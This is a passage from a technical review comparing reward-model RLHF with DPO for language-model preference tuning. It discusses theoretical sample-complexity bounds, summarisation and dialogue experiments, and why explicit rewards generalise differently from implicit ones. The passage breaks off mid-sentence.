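An earlier comparison by Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, does not assume sparsity. The reward is linear with $d_R$ weights, the policy is log-linear with $d_P$ weights, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. They measure how far the policy's expected true reward falls short of the maximum, without subtracting a KL penalty. Apart from factors for coverage, the statistical part of the shortfall is

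$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

Both routes also lose up to $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the highest-reward policy and the reference policy, because the penalty holds them back. For 10,000 comparisons, again without constants, the statistical parts are:

| $d_R$ | $d_P$ | $\beta$ | RLHF | DPO | Comparisons above which DPO's bound is lower |
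|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.316 | 1.000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.316 | 1.000 | 100,000 |

A larger $\beta$ reduces DPO's statistical error but increases the loss from staying near the reference policy. Nika and colleagues find that the best compromise is a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives DPO an error of the same order. The comparison with reward-model reinforcement learning then depends only on whether the reward or the policy has more weights. They expect the policy to have more when a task consists of a sequence of decisions, as writing text does.

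The value of $\beta$ also affects training time in their analysis. Each gradient step multiplies the bound on DPO's optimisation error by $1-\beta/n$, and the bound for the reward model by $1-1/n$. With 10,000 comparisons and $\beta = 0.1$, halving the bound takes about 69,000 steps for DPO and 6,900 for the reward model.

When the reward and the policy use the same features, however, both routes produce the same policy from the same data and the same $\beta$, as the linear case shows. Any valid bound for one therefore also holds for the other, and the two rates differ only because the proofs use different methods. Nika and colleagues' bounds are more informative when $d_P$ is much larger than $d_R$.

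Nika and colleagues also conclude that RLHF has the smaller shortfall when there are fewer comparisons than weights, as is usual for large language models. But $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ is then above 1, and the shortfall can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound gives no information unless its constants are small.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work suggests that methods other than DPO can also achieve an error proportional to $1/n$. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes results for learning with a KL penalty in which the number of samples grows with $1/\varepsilon$ for a permitted shortfall of $\varepsilon$, provided that the data cover one good policy. Making the shortfall ten times smaller then takes 10 times as many samples, whereas it would take 100 times as many if the error shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For problems with a finite number of choices,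 *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* shows that an existing algorithm, KL-PCB, matches the statistical limit in each regime the paper considers.

The reward range and data coverage can matter as much as the number of features. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) compares guarantees for several variants of DPO. The error bound for χPO contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, so raising $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the comparisons needed by about 55. If the coverage coefficient becomes ten times worse, χPO's guarantee requires 10 times as many comparisons, while the guarantee for DPO with an added supervised fine-tuning term requires 10,000 times as many. But χPO's guarantee assumes that developers know the coverage coefficient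 and the distribution that produced the data.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, recommends explicit reward models when sample efficiency is a main concern, and DPO when the policy class can represent the preferences well. The advice about sample efficiency is reasonable, but the theory supports it less strongly than the bounds suggest. The experiment with GPT-2-large is better evidence, although it is small.

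Developers can also reduce the number of comparisons they need by choosing pairs more carefully. Under Bradley-Terry, estimating a reward difference of 3 to a given precision takes about 5.5 times as many labels as estimating a difference near zero, because nearly all the labels agree when the difference is 3. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds for DPO with a fixed labelling budget and uses them to select informative pairs. In its synthetic and language-model experiments, this selection needed less data than common rules of thumb. In the linear case, where the two losses are identical, choosing better pairs would help RLHF just as much.

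## Summarising Reddit posts with the same data and the same network

Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. They ran an experiment that nearly met this condition. Every model started from the same network and all the labels came from the same human comparisons, yet online DPO produced better summaries than ordinary DPO.

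### Two sources of training pairs

The task is to summarise a Reddit post in at most 53 tokens. Swamy and colleagues used two models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 summaries and used the result as the starting point for everything else. For ordinary DPO, they trained the fine-tuned model for one pass over about 92,900 preference pairs, with $\beta = 0.05$.

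Online DPO took four steps:

1. Train an explicit reward model on the same 92,900 pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model.
2. Sample 25 summaries of each post from the policy.
3. Rank them with the reward model, and make a new pair from the top and bottom summaries.
4. Train the policy on the new pairs with the DPO loss.

The team sampled all the summaries before training began, so "online" here means one round of fresh answers, not continuous sampling. GPT-4o then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts. The table shows average win rates over three random seeds:

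| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The fair comparisons are between policies that trained for the same number of steps. Starting from the fine-tuned model, online DPO beat one pass of DPO by 6.4 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger one. Online DPO on top of DPO beat two passes of DPO by 7.1 points. A win rate near 50% on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points, so gaps that appear at both sizes are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 60.8% and 59.4% is too small to interpret.

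Both methods use the DPO loss, so the experiment doesn't test PPO. It measures the combined effect of an explicit reward model and newly generated answers, but can't separate their effects because every online run used both.

The methods are also not perfectly matched. In the online runs, Swamy and colleagues multiplied the models' token scores by ten before computing probabilities, to match the low temperature at which they sampled. They also trained the explicit reward model with ten times DPO's learning rate and half its batch size. But they spent a lot of time tuning ordinary DPO, and its scores were well above those in earlier work.

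GPT-4o's preferences don't seem to explain the gap. The team also gave each policy a score that combined its fit to the preference data with its KL divergence from the reference policy. A round of online DPO improved this score too, so ordinary DPO had not found the best available policy by that measure.

### Five possible reasons for the gap

Fresh answers might be useful in themselves, because training can then correct the policy's own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues did not test this separately, because a reward model trained on the original pairs cannot add information about preferences. But fresh answers change which pairs enter the DPO loss. That alone can lead to a different policy if the policy is too small to fit every pair or training stops early.

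Ordinary DPO might also fail to keep the policy near the reference, as Song and colleagues' coverage theorems suggest. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it, because DPO with an added KL penalty still does worse than full online methods, and SimPO does well on several benchmarks without any reference policy. They also note that their ordinary and online runs used the same form of regularisation. This last argument is weak because the DPO loss directly constrains only the answers in its pairs, so the same loss controls the policy's typical answers better when those answers are in the data.

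A third possibility is that fresh answers make optimisation easier. Redundant information can reduce the computation a problem needs, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even if the original ones already determine the solution. To test this, the team added the posts from the fine-tuning data to the online runs, which nearly tripled the number of training pairs. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. Fresh pairs beyond the first 92,900 therefore helped very little, but the first 92,900 could still have made optimisation easier.

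Swamy and colleagues also tested whether online DPO does better because reward models learn from varied data better than policies do. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, so they built a narrower dataset by sampling two summaries per post from the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model and having GPT-4o choose the better one. DPO on these pairs reached 56.8%, online DPO from the fine-tuned model 58.8%, and online DPO from the DPO policy 65.2%. Adding an online stage after DPO therefore gained 8.4 points even on the narrower data, which suggests that varied data are not the main cause, although they did not run two passes of DPO for comparison.

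The same experiment gives some support to the first explanation. When ordinary DPO trained on the model's own summaries, online DPO from the same starting point was ahead by only 2.0 points, compared with 6.4 on the original data. Part of the original gap may therefore be due to the source of the summaries. But the labels also changed, and GPT-4o was both labeller and judge, so the size of this effect is unclear.

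The fifth explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better. Swamy and colleagues compared them with DPO's implicit reward and with a version of the implicit reward that leaves out the reference policy. The table shows how much probability each gave to the human labels on held-out pairs:

| Reward | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
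| Implicit reward without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Explicit reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

An implicit reward that has not moved from the reference policy scores 0.5. The team then used each reward to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries, and with enough summaries to choose from, the order was the same as in the table. So the explicit reward models generalised better. Swamy and colleagues don't regard this as a full explanation, because it doesn't explain why models with the same starting point and data differ even on familiar kinds of summary. The higher learning rate could be part of the explanation. A likelihood score also depends on the size of the reward differences, and a small $\beta$ combined with a low learning rate keeps DPO's differences small.

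### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that summarisation has a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. A reward model only scores the finished summary, while a policy has to choose each token so that it fits the rest of the summary.

Besides a gap of this kind, the explanation assumes that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to express both. The gap is not enough by itself because, if the reward model and the policy are the same size and can express the same functions, training selects from equally many functions for each.

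Given these two assumptions, reward modelling finds a fairly simple reward, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for it. The two-stage route therefore searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies and needs more data to find a good one. Swamy and colleagues conclude that the advantage of the two-stage route is that it needs less data.

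Theorem 3.1 of Swamy and colleagues makes part of this precise. For any set of rewards $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$, if the policy class contains the optimal policy for each reward and optimisation is exact, the two-stage route gives the policy that best fits the labels among those optimal policies. DPO would give the same result if developers could restrict it to the same policies, but the only practical way they know to do so is to train a reward model first. The theorem holds for any set of rewards, simple or not, so it does not show that training favours simple rewards or that people's preferences about summaries correspond to a simple reward.

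The evidence for a simple reward comes from varying the size of the reward model. A much smaller reward model did almost as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one at choosing the best of up to 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. For the 1.4-billion-parameter policy, larger reward models brought no clear improvement. A larger policy did raise the win rate. These results fit the idea that judging summaries takes a smaller network than writing them. But all the reward models learned from the same comparisons, so a shortage of data could have limited the larger ones.

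*The Future of Facts* (2026) supports the idea that judging comes first. It compares questions such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" with questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and finds that language models of different sizes learn to verify a fact before they can generate it. Verification also degrades less when training continues on new material. The paper compares two abilities of the same model, though, not a policy with a separately trained reward model.

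If the advantage comes from needing less data, it should disappear with unlimited comparisons. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues trained both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They conclude that DPO would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains to catch up on summarisation. One would also expect a constant gap if the cause had nothing to do with the amount of data.

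### Removing the advantage

Swamy and colleagues then changed the task so that judging would no longer be easier than writing. If their explanation is right, a round of online DPO should then bring little or no improvement.

In one version, the model had to summarise each post in two words. Writing so few tokens takes little planning, so the policy's task is about as simple as the reward model's. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs, wrote the reference summaries and judged the results on 6,000 posts.

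The other version kept the usual summary length but used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference. The models could not see the reference, so a perfect reward model would have to store the reference text for every post. A model that stored those texts could also write the best summary by copying the right one, so judging summaries in this version was as hard as writing them.

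| Task (1.4 billion parameters) | DPO | Online DPO on top of DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries, human labels | 49.7% | 59.3% | +9.6 points |
| Normal summaries, GPT-4o labels | 56.8% | 65.2% | +8.4 points |
| Two-word summaries | 21.9% | 23.2% | +1.3 points |
| ROUGE-L as the reward | 0.354 | 0.352 | −0.002 |

Both results agree with the prediction. In the ROUGE-L experiment, a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score to 0.358, so there was still room for improvement.

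The result of the two-word experiment has other possible explanations. Short summaries leave fewer possible answers, so the original pairs cover more of them and fresh answers add less. The sampling temperature of 0.1 may also matter, because it raises the ratio between two options' probabilities to the tenth power. If a model has only two candidate summaries and one is 1.5 times as likely as the other, the ratio becomes 58, and there is a 65% chance that all 25 samples are identical. The top and bottom summaries are then the same, and the policy learns nothing from the pair. Longer summaries are less prone to this because samples can differ in many more places.

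Neither of these problems applies to the ROUGE-L experiment, which used summaries of normal length. Its reward model may have been poor because it had to predict how well a summary would match a text it was not given. That fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation, but it also fits any other explanation in which online DPO needs an accurate reward model. Together, the two experiments show that online DPO's advantage depends on the task, which counts against the idea that fresh answers help regardless of the task, but they don't show that the generation-verification gap is the cause.

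### Judging without being able to generate

The generation-verification gap does not in general explain why implicit rewards are less accurate than explicit ones. Swamy and colleagues use it to explain this result on their held-out pairs, arguing that a DPO policy might judge responses less well because it also has to learn the harder task of generating them. But in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can learn to judge responses without the policy learning to generate them.

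The proof considers tasks in which every answer is either correct or incorrect. An implicit reward counts as a verifier if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Theorem 1 shows that this is possible even if the policy's chance of producing a correct answer satisfies

$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

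The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference policy, regardless of how high that probability is. Multiplying the reference probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and renormalising gives a new policy whose implicit reward is exactly $\delta$ higher for every correct answer than for any incorrect one. If the reference policy gives a correct answer once in a billion attempts, with $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, then despite this perfect ranking the new policy still gives a correct answer only about once in 45,000 attempts.

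The same policy is optimal for RLHF when correct answers get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. So training with an explicit reward model would not produce a good generator either, unless developers lowered $\beta$ or increased the reward.

Razin and colleagues tested the theorem on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no efficient method for finding a Hamiltonian cycle exists unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (P = NP). Each prompt described a graph with at least one such cycle. The preferred answer was a cycle, and the rejected answer listed the vertices in an order that did not form one.

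The team trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B with three random seeds. Both classified every training pair correctly. On the test pairs, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit reward model was 98.0% accurate. The policy behind the implicit reward generated no correct cycles, even for graphs in its training data. The difference in accuracy is small, but under the explanation being tested, the implicit reward should have been clearly less accurate.

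The Hamiltonian-cycle result refutes the claim that an implicit reward must be less accurate whenever generating is harder than judging. Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit reward's lower accuracy on ordinary text to its greater sensitivity to exact wording. The result does not refute Swamy and colleagues' measurements. The experiment also did not test the part of their explanation that the two-stage route needs fewer comparisons to reach a good policy, because it did not vary the number of comparisons or train a policy on the explicit reward model.

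Summaries also differ from Hamiltonian cycles in how early the policy has to distinguish good answers from bad ones. In the billion-to-one example, the reference policy will almost certainly fail whatever the first few tokens are, so those tokens have almost no value. By the formula for token values, a beginning that leads to a correct answer once in a billion times has a value of only 0.000002. A policy can therefore leave its early tokens almost unchanged and separate correct answers from incorrect ones near the end, when most of the answer is there to check. Good summaries are much more common. If half the continuations of a beginning are good, its value is 0.93, and the policy has to represent such values from the first token. An implicit reward may therefore be harder to learn for summaries than for Hamiltonian cycles, although neither team tested this.

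### A similar experiment with dialogue

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ran the closest later experiment, reported in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They also used Pythia models and trained the explicit reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint, but on a much smaller dataset, with 4,700 training prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels under the Bradley-Terry model and scored the final answers, so the true reward was known.

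Their version of online DPO had three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight fresh answers per prompt. The explicit reward model chose the best and worst of the eight. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the policy's implicit reward made the choice, which separates the two factors that Swamy and colleagues had combined. The figures are averages of two win rates, one against the starting policy and one against the preferred answers, for the 2.8-billion-parameter model:

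| Training | Fresh answers | Reward that labels them | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | No | None | 63.26% |
| Three rounds | Yes | Implicit | 66.76% |
| Three rounds | Yes | Explicit | 72.69% |

Fresh answers with implicit labels account for 3.5 points of the gap, and switching to an explicit reward model accounts for another 5.9. Both changes seem to matter, and the switch seems to matter more. The split is approximate because the team again trained the explicit reward model with ten times the policy's learning rate.

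Online DPO lost its advantage when the labels were very noisy. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, it still led ordinary DPO, at 54.40% against 49.13%. With 45% flipped, online DPO fell to 11.33% and ordinary DPO to 37.62%. At that level of noise, an answer that should win 80% of comparisons wins only 53%. The explicit reward model then makes many mistakes, and online training keeps moving the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

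Zhang and colleagues give a different explanation for why explicit reward models learn better. They trained an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward on random labels, this time with the same learning rate. The implicit reward memorised the labels almost perfectly within three passes through the data, while the explicit model stayed at chance. The two differ only in their last layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the explicit model and 103 million in the implicit one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward can express more functions and therefore needs more data.

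Their theorem bounds the error for a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate preference models that includes the true one. After $n$ comparisons, the error is at most $2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$. With 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the bound rises from 0.020 for a thousand candidates to 0.034 for a million. Real networks don't form a finite set, so the bound only illustrates the direction of the effect.

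On this account, as on Swamy and colleagues', the explicit reward model has an easier search, but the explanation does not depend on writing being harder than judging. The rest of the network was trainable in both cases, so an explicit reward model could probably memorise random labels too if trained for long enough. The experiment shows which functions training finds quickly, and the argument about simple rewards depends on the same thing.

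*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, found the opposite when it compared ordinary and online DPO on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. Ordinary DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model throughout. The same external reward model scored the answers for both methods, so the comparison isolates the effect of sampling during training. *CroCo* attributes online DPO's failure to a feedback loop in which the policy increasingly exploits the reward model's biases.

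## Scoring paraphrased answers: the explicit and the implicit reward compared

In the Reddit and dialogue experiments, explicit reward models did better than DPO's implicit reward, but they were trained with ten times the learning rate. Razin and colleagues used the same learning rate for both and still found a gap on chat data. They attribute the gap to how each reward depends on an answer's exact wording.

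An explicit reward model applies a linear layer with weights $u$ to the last hidden state $h_{x,y}$, the vector that the network computes after reading the prompt and the whole answer:

$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y) = \langle u,\, h_{x,y}\rangle$$

The implicit reward comes from the token probabilities, which the network computes from the hidden states before each token. Developers can train the explicit and implicit rewards on the same pairs with the same loss. But Swamy and colleagues' finite-data theorem requires that the two can express the same reward functions, and starting from the same network does not guarantee this.

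Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already compared the two on unfamiliar data in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one of three preference datasets and tested them on that dataset and five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, so the two were about equal. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

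### What one training step does to an unseen answer

Razin and colleagues calculate how a single gradient step on one preference pair changes the score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They assume that the hidden states stay fixed, so training changes only the last layer. For the explicit reward, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

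where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the pair's gradient weight. The score rises if the new answer's hidden state is more closely aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected one's. Hidden states capture much of a text's meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer should gain too, even if it shares no words with it.

The implicit reward's change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer. Each term is the inner product of the hidden states before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient $\rho$. Terms for the preferred answer count positively and terms for the rejected answer negatively, and $\eta g\beta^2$ multiplies the total. For a token $a$ in the new answer and a token $b$ in the training answer,

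$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the positions of $a$ and $b$, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is positive for identical tokens. For different tokens it can be negative, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms.

Suppose training prefers "yes" to "no", and the other possible answers are "certainly" and "nope". The model gives the four answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with $\beta = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$, $g = 0.5$ and a prompt whose hidden state has length 1:

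| Answer | Hidden state after the answer | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (preferred) | (1, 0) | +0.100 | +0.045 |
| no (rejected) | (−1, 0) | −0.100 | −0.055 |
| certainly (unseen) | (0.9, 0.3) | +0.090 | −0.005 |
| nope (unseen) | (−0.8, 0.4) | −0.080 | −0.005 |

After one step, the explicit reward ranks "certainly" above "nope". The implicit reward falls by the same amount for both, because raising the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of every other answer, including its synonym "certainly".

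### Theorem 2 and its restrictions

Theorem 2 extends this result to a full training run. Besides fixed hidden states, it assumes that all training answers are one token long, that both kinds of reward can fit every training pair, and that the learning rate is small enough. The test answers are also single tokens, and none of them appears as an answer in the training data.

Under these conditions, both rewards eventually fit the training pairs perfectly. On the test pairs, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 0.5 throughout training. Each token has its own row of weights in the last layer, and the difference between two implicit rewards in a training pair has no gradient with respect to the rows of unseen tokens, so training never changes those rows. Two unseen answers therefore always have equal implicit rewards, and a tie counts as half correct.

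The explicit reward does at least as well, late enough in training, as a particular set of weights:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle u,\, h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every training pair}$$

The weights $u^*$ are the smallest that score every preferred answer at least 1 point above the rejected one. In the example, $u^* = (0.5, 0)$, which gives "certainly" a score of 0.45 and "nope" a score of −0.40. If the hidden states did not place "certainly" near "yes", the theorem would give no guarantee for the explicit reward.

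The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of fixed hidden states. When training also moves them, as in likelihood displacement, "certainly" could gain on "nope" under the implicit reward too if the vector for "certainly" is similar to that for "yes". The theorem also covers new answers, not new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the answers stay the same.

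### Agreeing in different words

To test the prediction with all weights trainable, Razin and colleagues took statements from a dataset about personality and asked four small language models whether they agreed. They wrote four answers that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". The agreeing answer was always the preferred one. After training on 80 prompts, they tested both rewards on the original answers and on paraphrases:

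| Answers | Prompts | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | New | 1 | 0.019 |

The implicit reward ranked nearly every paraphrased pair the wrong way round, so its accuracy was far below the 0.5 of Theorem 2. Something must have pushed the scores in the wrong direction.

The opening words are a likely cause. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My response would be", and two of the four disagreeing training answers begin with "My judgement". Training makes "My" a less likely opening, which lowers the implicit reward of the agreeing paraphrases. The disagreeing paraphrases begin with "I lean toward", and no training answer begins with "I". The result supports the claim that implicit rewards depend on shared tokens, but other paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to one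 half. Changing the learning rate or $\beta$ made little difference.

### Six models on chat, maths and code

The larger tests used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, each with three random seeds. Razin and colleagues trained both rewards on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback until they fitted the pairs about equally well. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the held-out answers or translated them into French and Spanish. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, 39 kept the original meaning.

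In a second setting, they trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions. RewardBench, a general test for reward models, supplied further maths and code pairs. The table shows average accuracies:

| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.487 | 0.475 |
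| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 | 0.467 | 0.433 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 0.645 | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.475 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 | 0.485 | 0.462 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardBench maths | 0.513 | 0.737 | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.604 | 0.740 |

After chat training, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward on every kind of chat data. Its average accuracy on the reworded and translated answers was 0.665, against 0.602 for the implicit reward. This lead of 6.3 points was smaller than its 10.6-point lead on the original wording. Both rewards lost about 7 points on paraphrased answers, and the explicit reward lost more than the implicit reward on translated ones. Razin and colleagues argue that rewording did not widen the gap because held-out answers already differ in wording from the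 training answers, so the ordinary test also lowers the accuracy of a reward that depends on tokens.

On maths and code, the chat-trained implicit reward averaged 0.720, against 0.621 for the explicit reward, so explicit reward models do not always generalise better. About three quarters of this lead comes from RewardBench maths, where the explicit reward scored close to chance, and the two tied on RewardMATH. The code result is more consistent, because the implicit reward also led on code after maths training, by 0.740 to 0.604.

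The experiments do not explain this advantage. It may arise because correct and incorrect code differ by only a few tokens, which a score built from individual tokens could detect more easily than one built from a single summary of the whole answer. The advantage doesn't seem to extend to every change of subject. When Lin and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles, the explicit reward was still more accurate.

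The explicit and implicit rewards differ most on RewardBench maths, which Razin and colleagues treat as reworded maths for the models trained on RewardMATH. For those models, the explicit reward scored 0.988 and the implicit reward 0.515. The implicit reward did better on these pairs after training on chat than after training on maths. This fits the idea that it had learned the wording of the RewardMATH solutions, although RewardBench may also differ from RewardMATH in other ways.

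Lin and colleagues found no gap between the explicit and implicit rewards on held-out data from the training dataset, whereas Razin and colleagues found one in all 18 of their chat comparisons. Razin and colleagues' small training set may explain the difference. In Shi and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2-large, the explicit reward's advantage also appeared as the number of training comparisons fell.

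### Other explanations for the gap

An explicit reward model computes its score from only the final hidden state, while the implicit reward also depends on the earlier ones and subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested both differences with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained an explicit reward model on the average of all hidden states in the answer, and an implicit reward without a reference policy. Neither change removed the gap between the two kinds of reward.

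Zhang and colleagues had blamed the size of the implicit reward's last layer. A third kind of reward model gives some evidence against this. It inserts the prompt and answer into a new prompt asking whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. It therefore keeps the full output layer, yet after chat training it scored 0.714 on held-out data, 0.666 on reworded answers and 0.616 on maths and code, much like the explicit reward. The comparison isn't exact, because this model trains with a different loss and its score depends mainly on the weights for two tokens.

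Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, compared released models from the Tulu 3 family. Each of their 1,097 test cases has four answers in different styles, and each prompt describes a situation that suits just one of them. The explicit reward model chose the better of two answers 62.68% of the time, and the DPO model's implicit reward did so 55.38% of the time. When choosing among all four answers, where guessing gives 25%, the explicit reward scored 39.26% and the implicit reward 31.07%. The explicit reward also led on the reasoning prompts. This is consistent with its weakness on maths and code, because the test varies the style of the answers and not their correctness.

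### From accurate scores to a better policy

A reward's accuracy affects a policy most directly when the reward labels new answers. Lin and colleagues tested this with two rounds of online DPO on Gemma-2B, using prompts that neither reward had seen in training. The figures are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

| Reward that labels the answers | Before training | After ordinary DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
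|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Both rewards improved the policy, but the explicit reward's gain over ordinary DPO was almost four times as large. The experiment used only one small model, but its result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' dialogue experiment.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even if a reward model is accurate, reinforcement learning is slow when it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually writes. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability. A reward model that scores them 1 and 0 and another that scores them 0.01 and 0 are both perfectly accurate, but the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds is 0.25 for the first and 0.0025 for the second. A reward model can separate one policy's answers well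 and another's poorly, so the best reward model depends on the policy.

Razin and colleagues measured the average gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all scores. After chat training, the gap on held-out data was 1.014 for the explicit reward and 0.813 for the implicit reward. The explicit reward also had the larger gap on maths and code, where it was less accurate. A large gap helps only if the ranking is right. On RewardBench maths, the explicit reward's gap was 1.092 but its accuracy was 0.513, so reinforcement learning could move a policy quickly in a direction that is wrong about half the time. These gaps come from fixed test pairs, whereas the theorem is about answers sampled from the policy.

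With ordinary DPO, accuracy is even less closely tied to quality, since a policy with an accurate implicit reward may rarely write good answers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tracked how often a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the preferred answer the higher probability during DPO training. Early in training, this ranking accuracy and the win rate rose together. As the model moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving.

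Razin and colleagues took their implicit rewards from policies that had moved very far from the reference policy. The average training loss on chat was below 0.04, which requires an average implicit reward difference of at least 3.2. With $\beta = 0.01$, the log-odds between the two answers in a pair must have changed by at least 320 on average. The tests therefore measure how well such a policy scores answers, but give little evidence about the quality of the answers it would write.

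Razin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward's dependence on wording may still help explain why DPO does worse than reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model. During reinforcement learning, the policy may produce a good paraphrase of a preferred answer, which an explicit reward model can score highly. In ordinary DPO, the paraphrase becomes more likely only if updates on other wordings happen to raise its probability. Razin and colleagues did not train policies with PPO to test this.

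### Improving the implicit reward

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) tried to control how individual tokens contribute to the implicit reward. They found that a few tokens can dominate it. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens had a log-probability ratio between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest ratio in an answer was typically around −10. A token with a ratio of −10 cancels the gains from 100 tokens with ratios of 0.1.

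Their method, N-DPO, uses length-normalised probabilities in the DPO loss and adds the penalty

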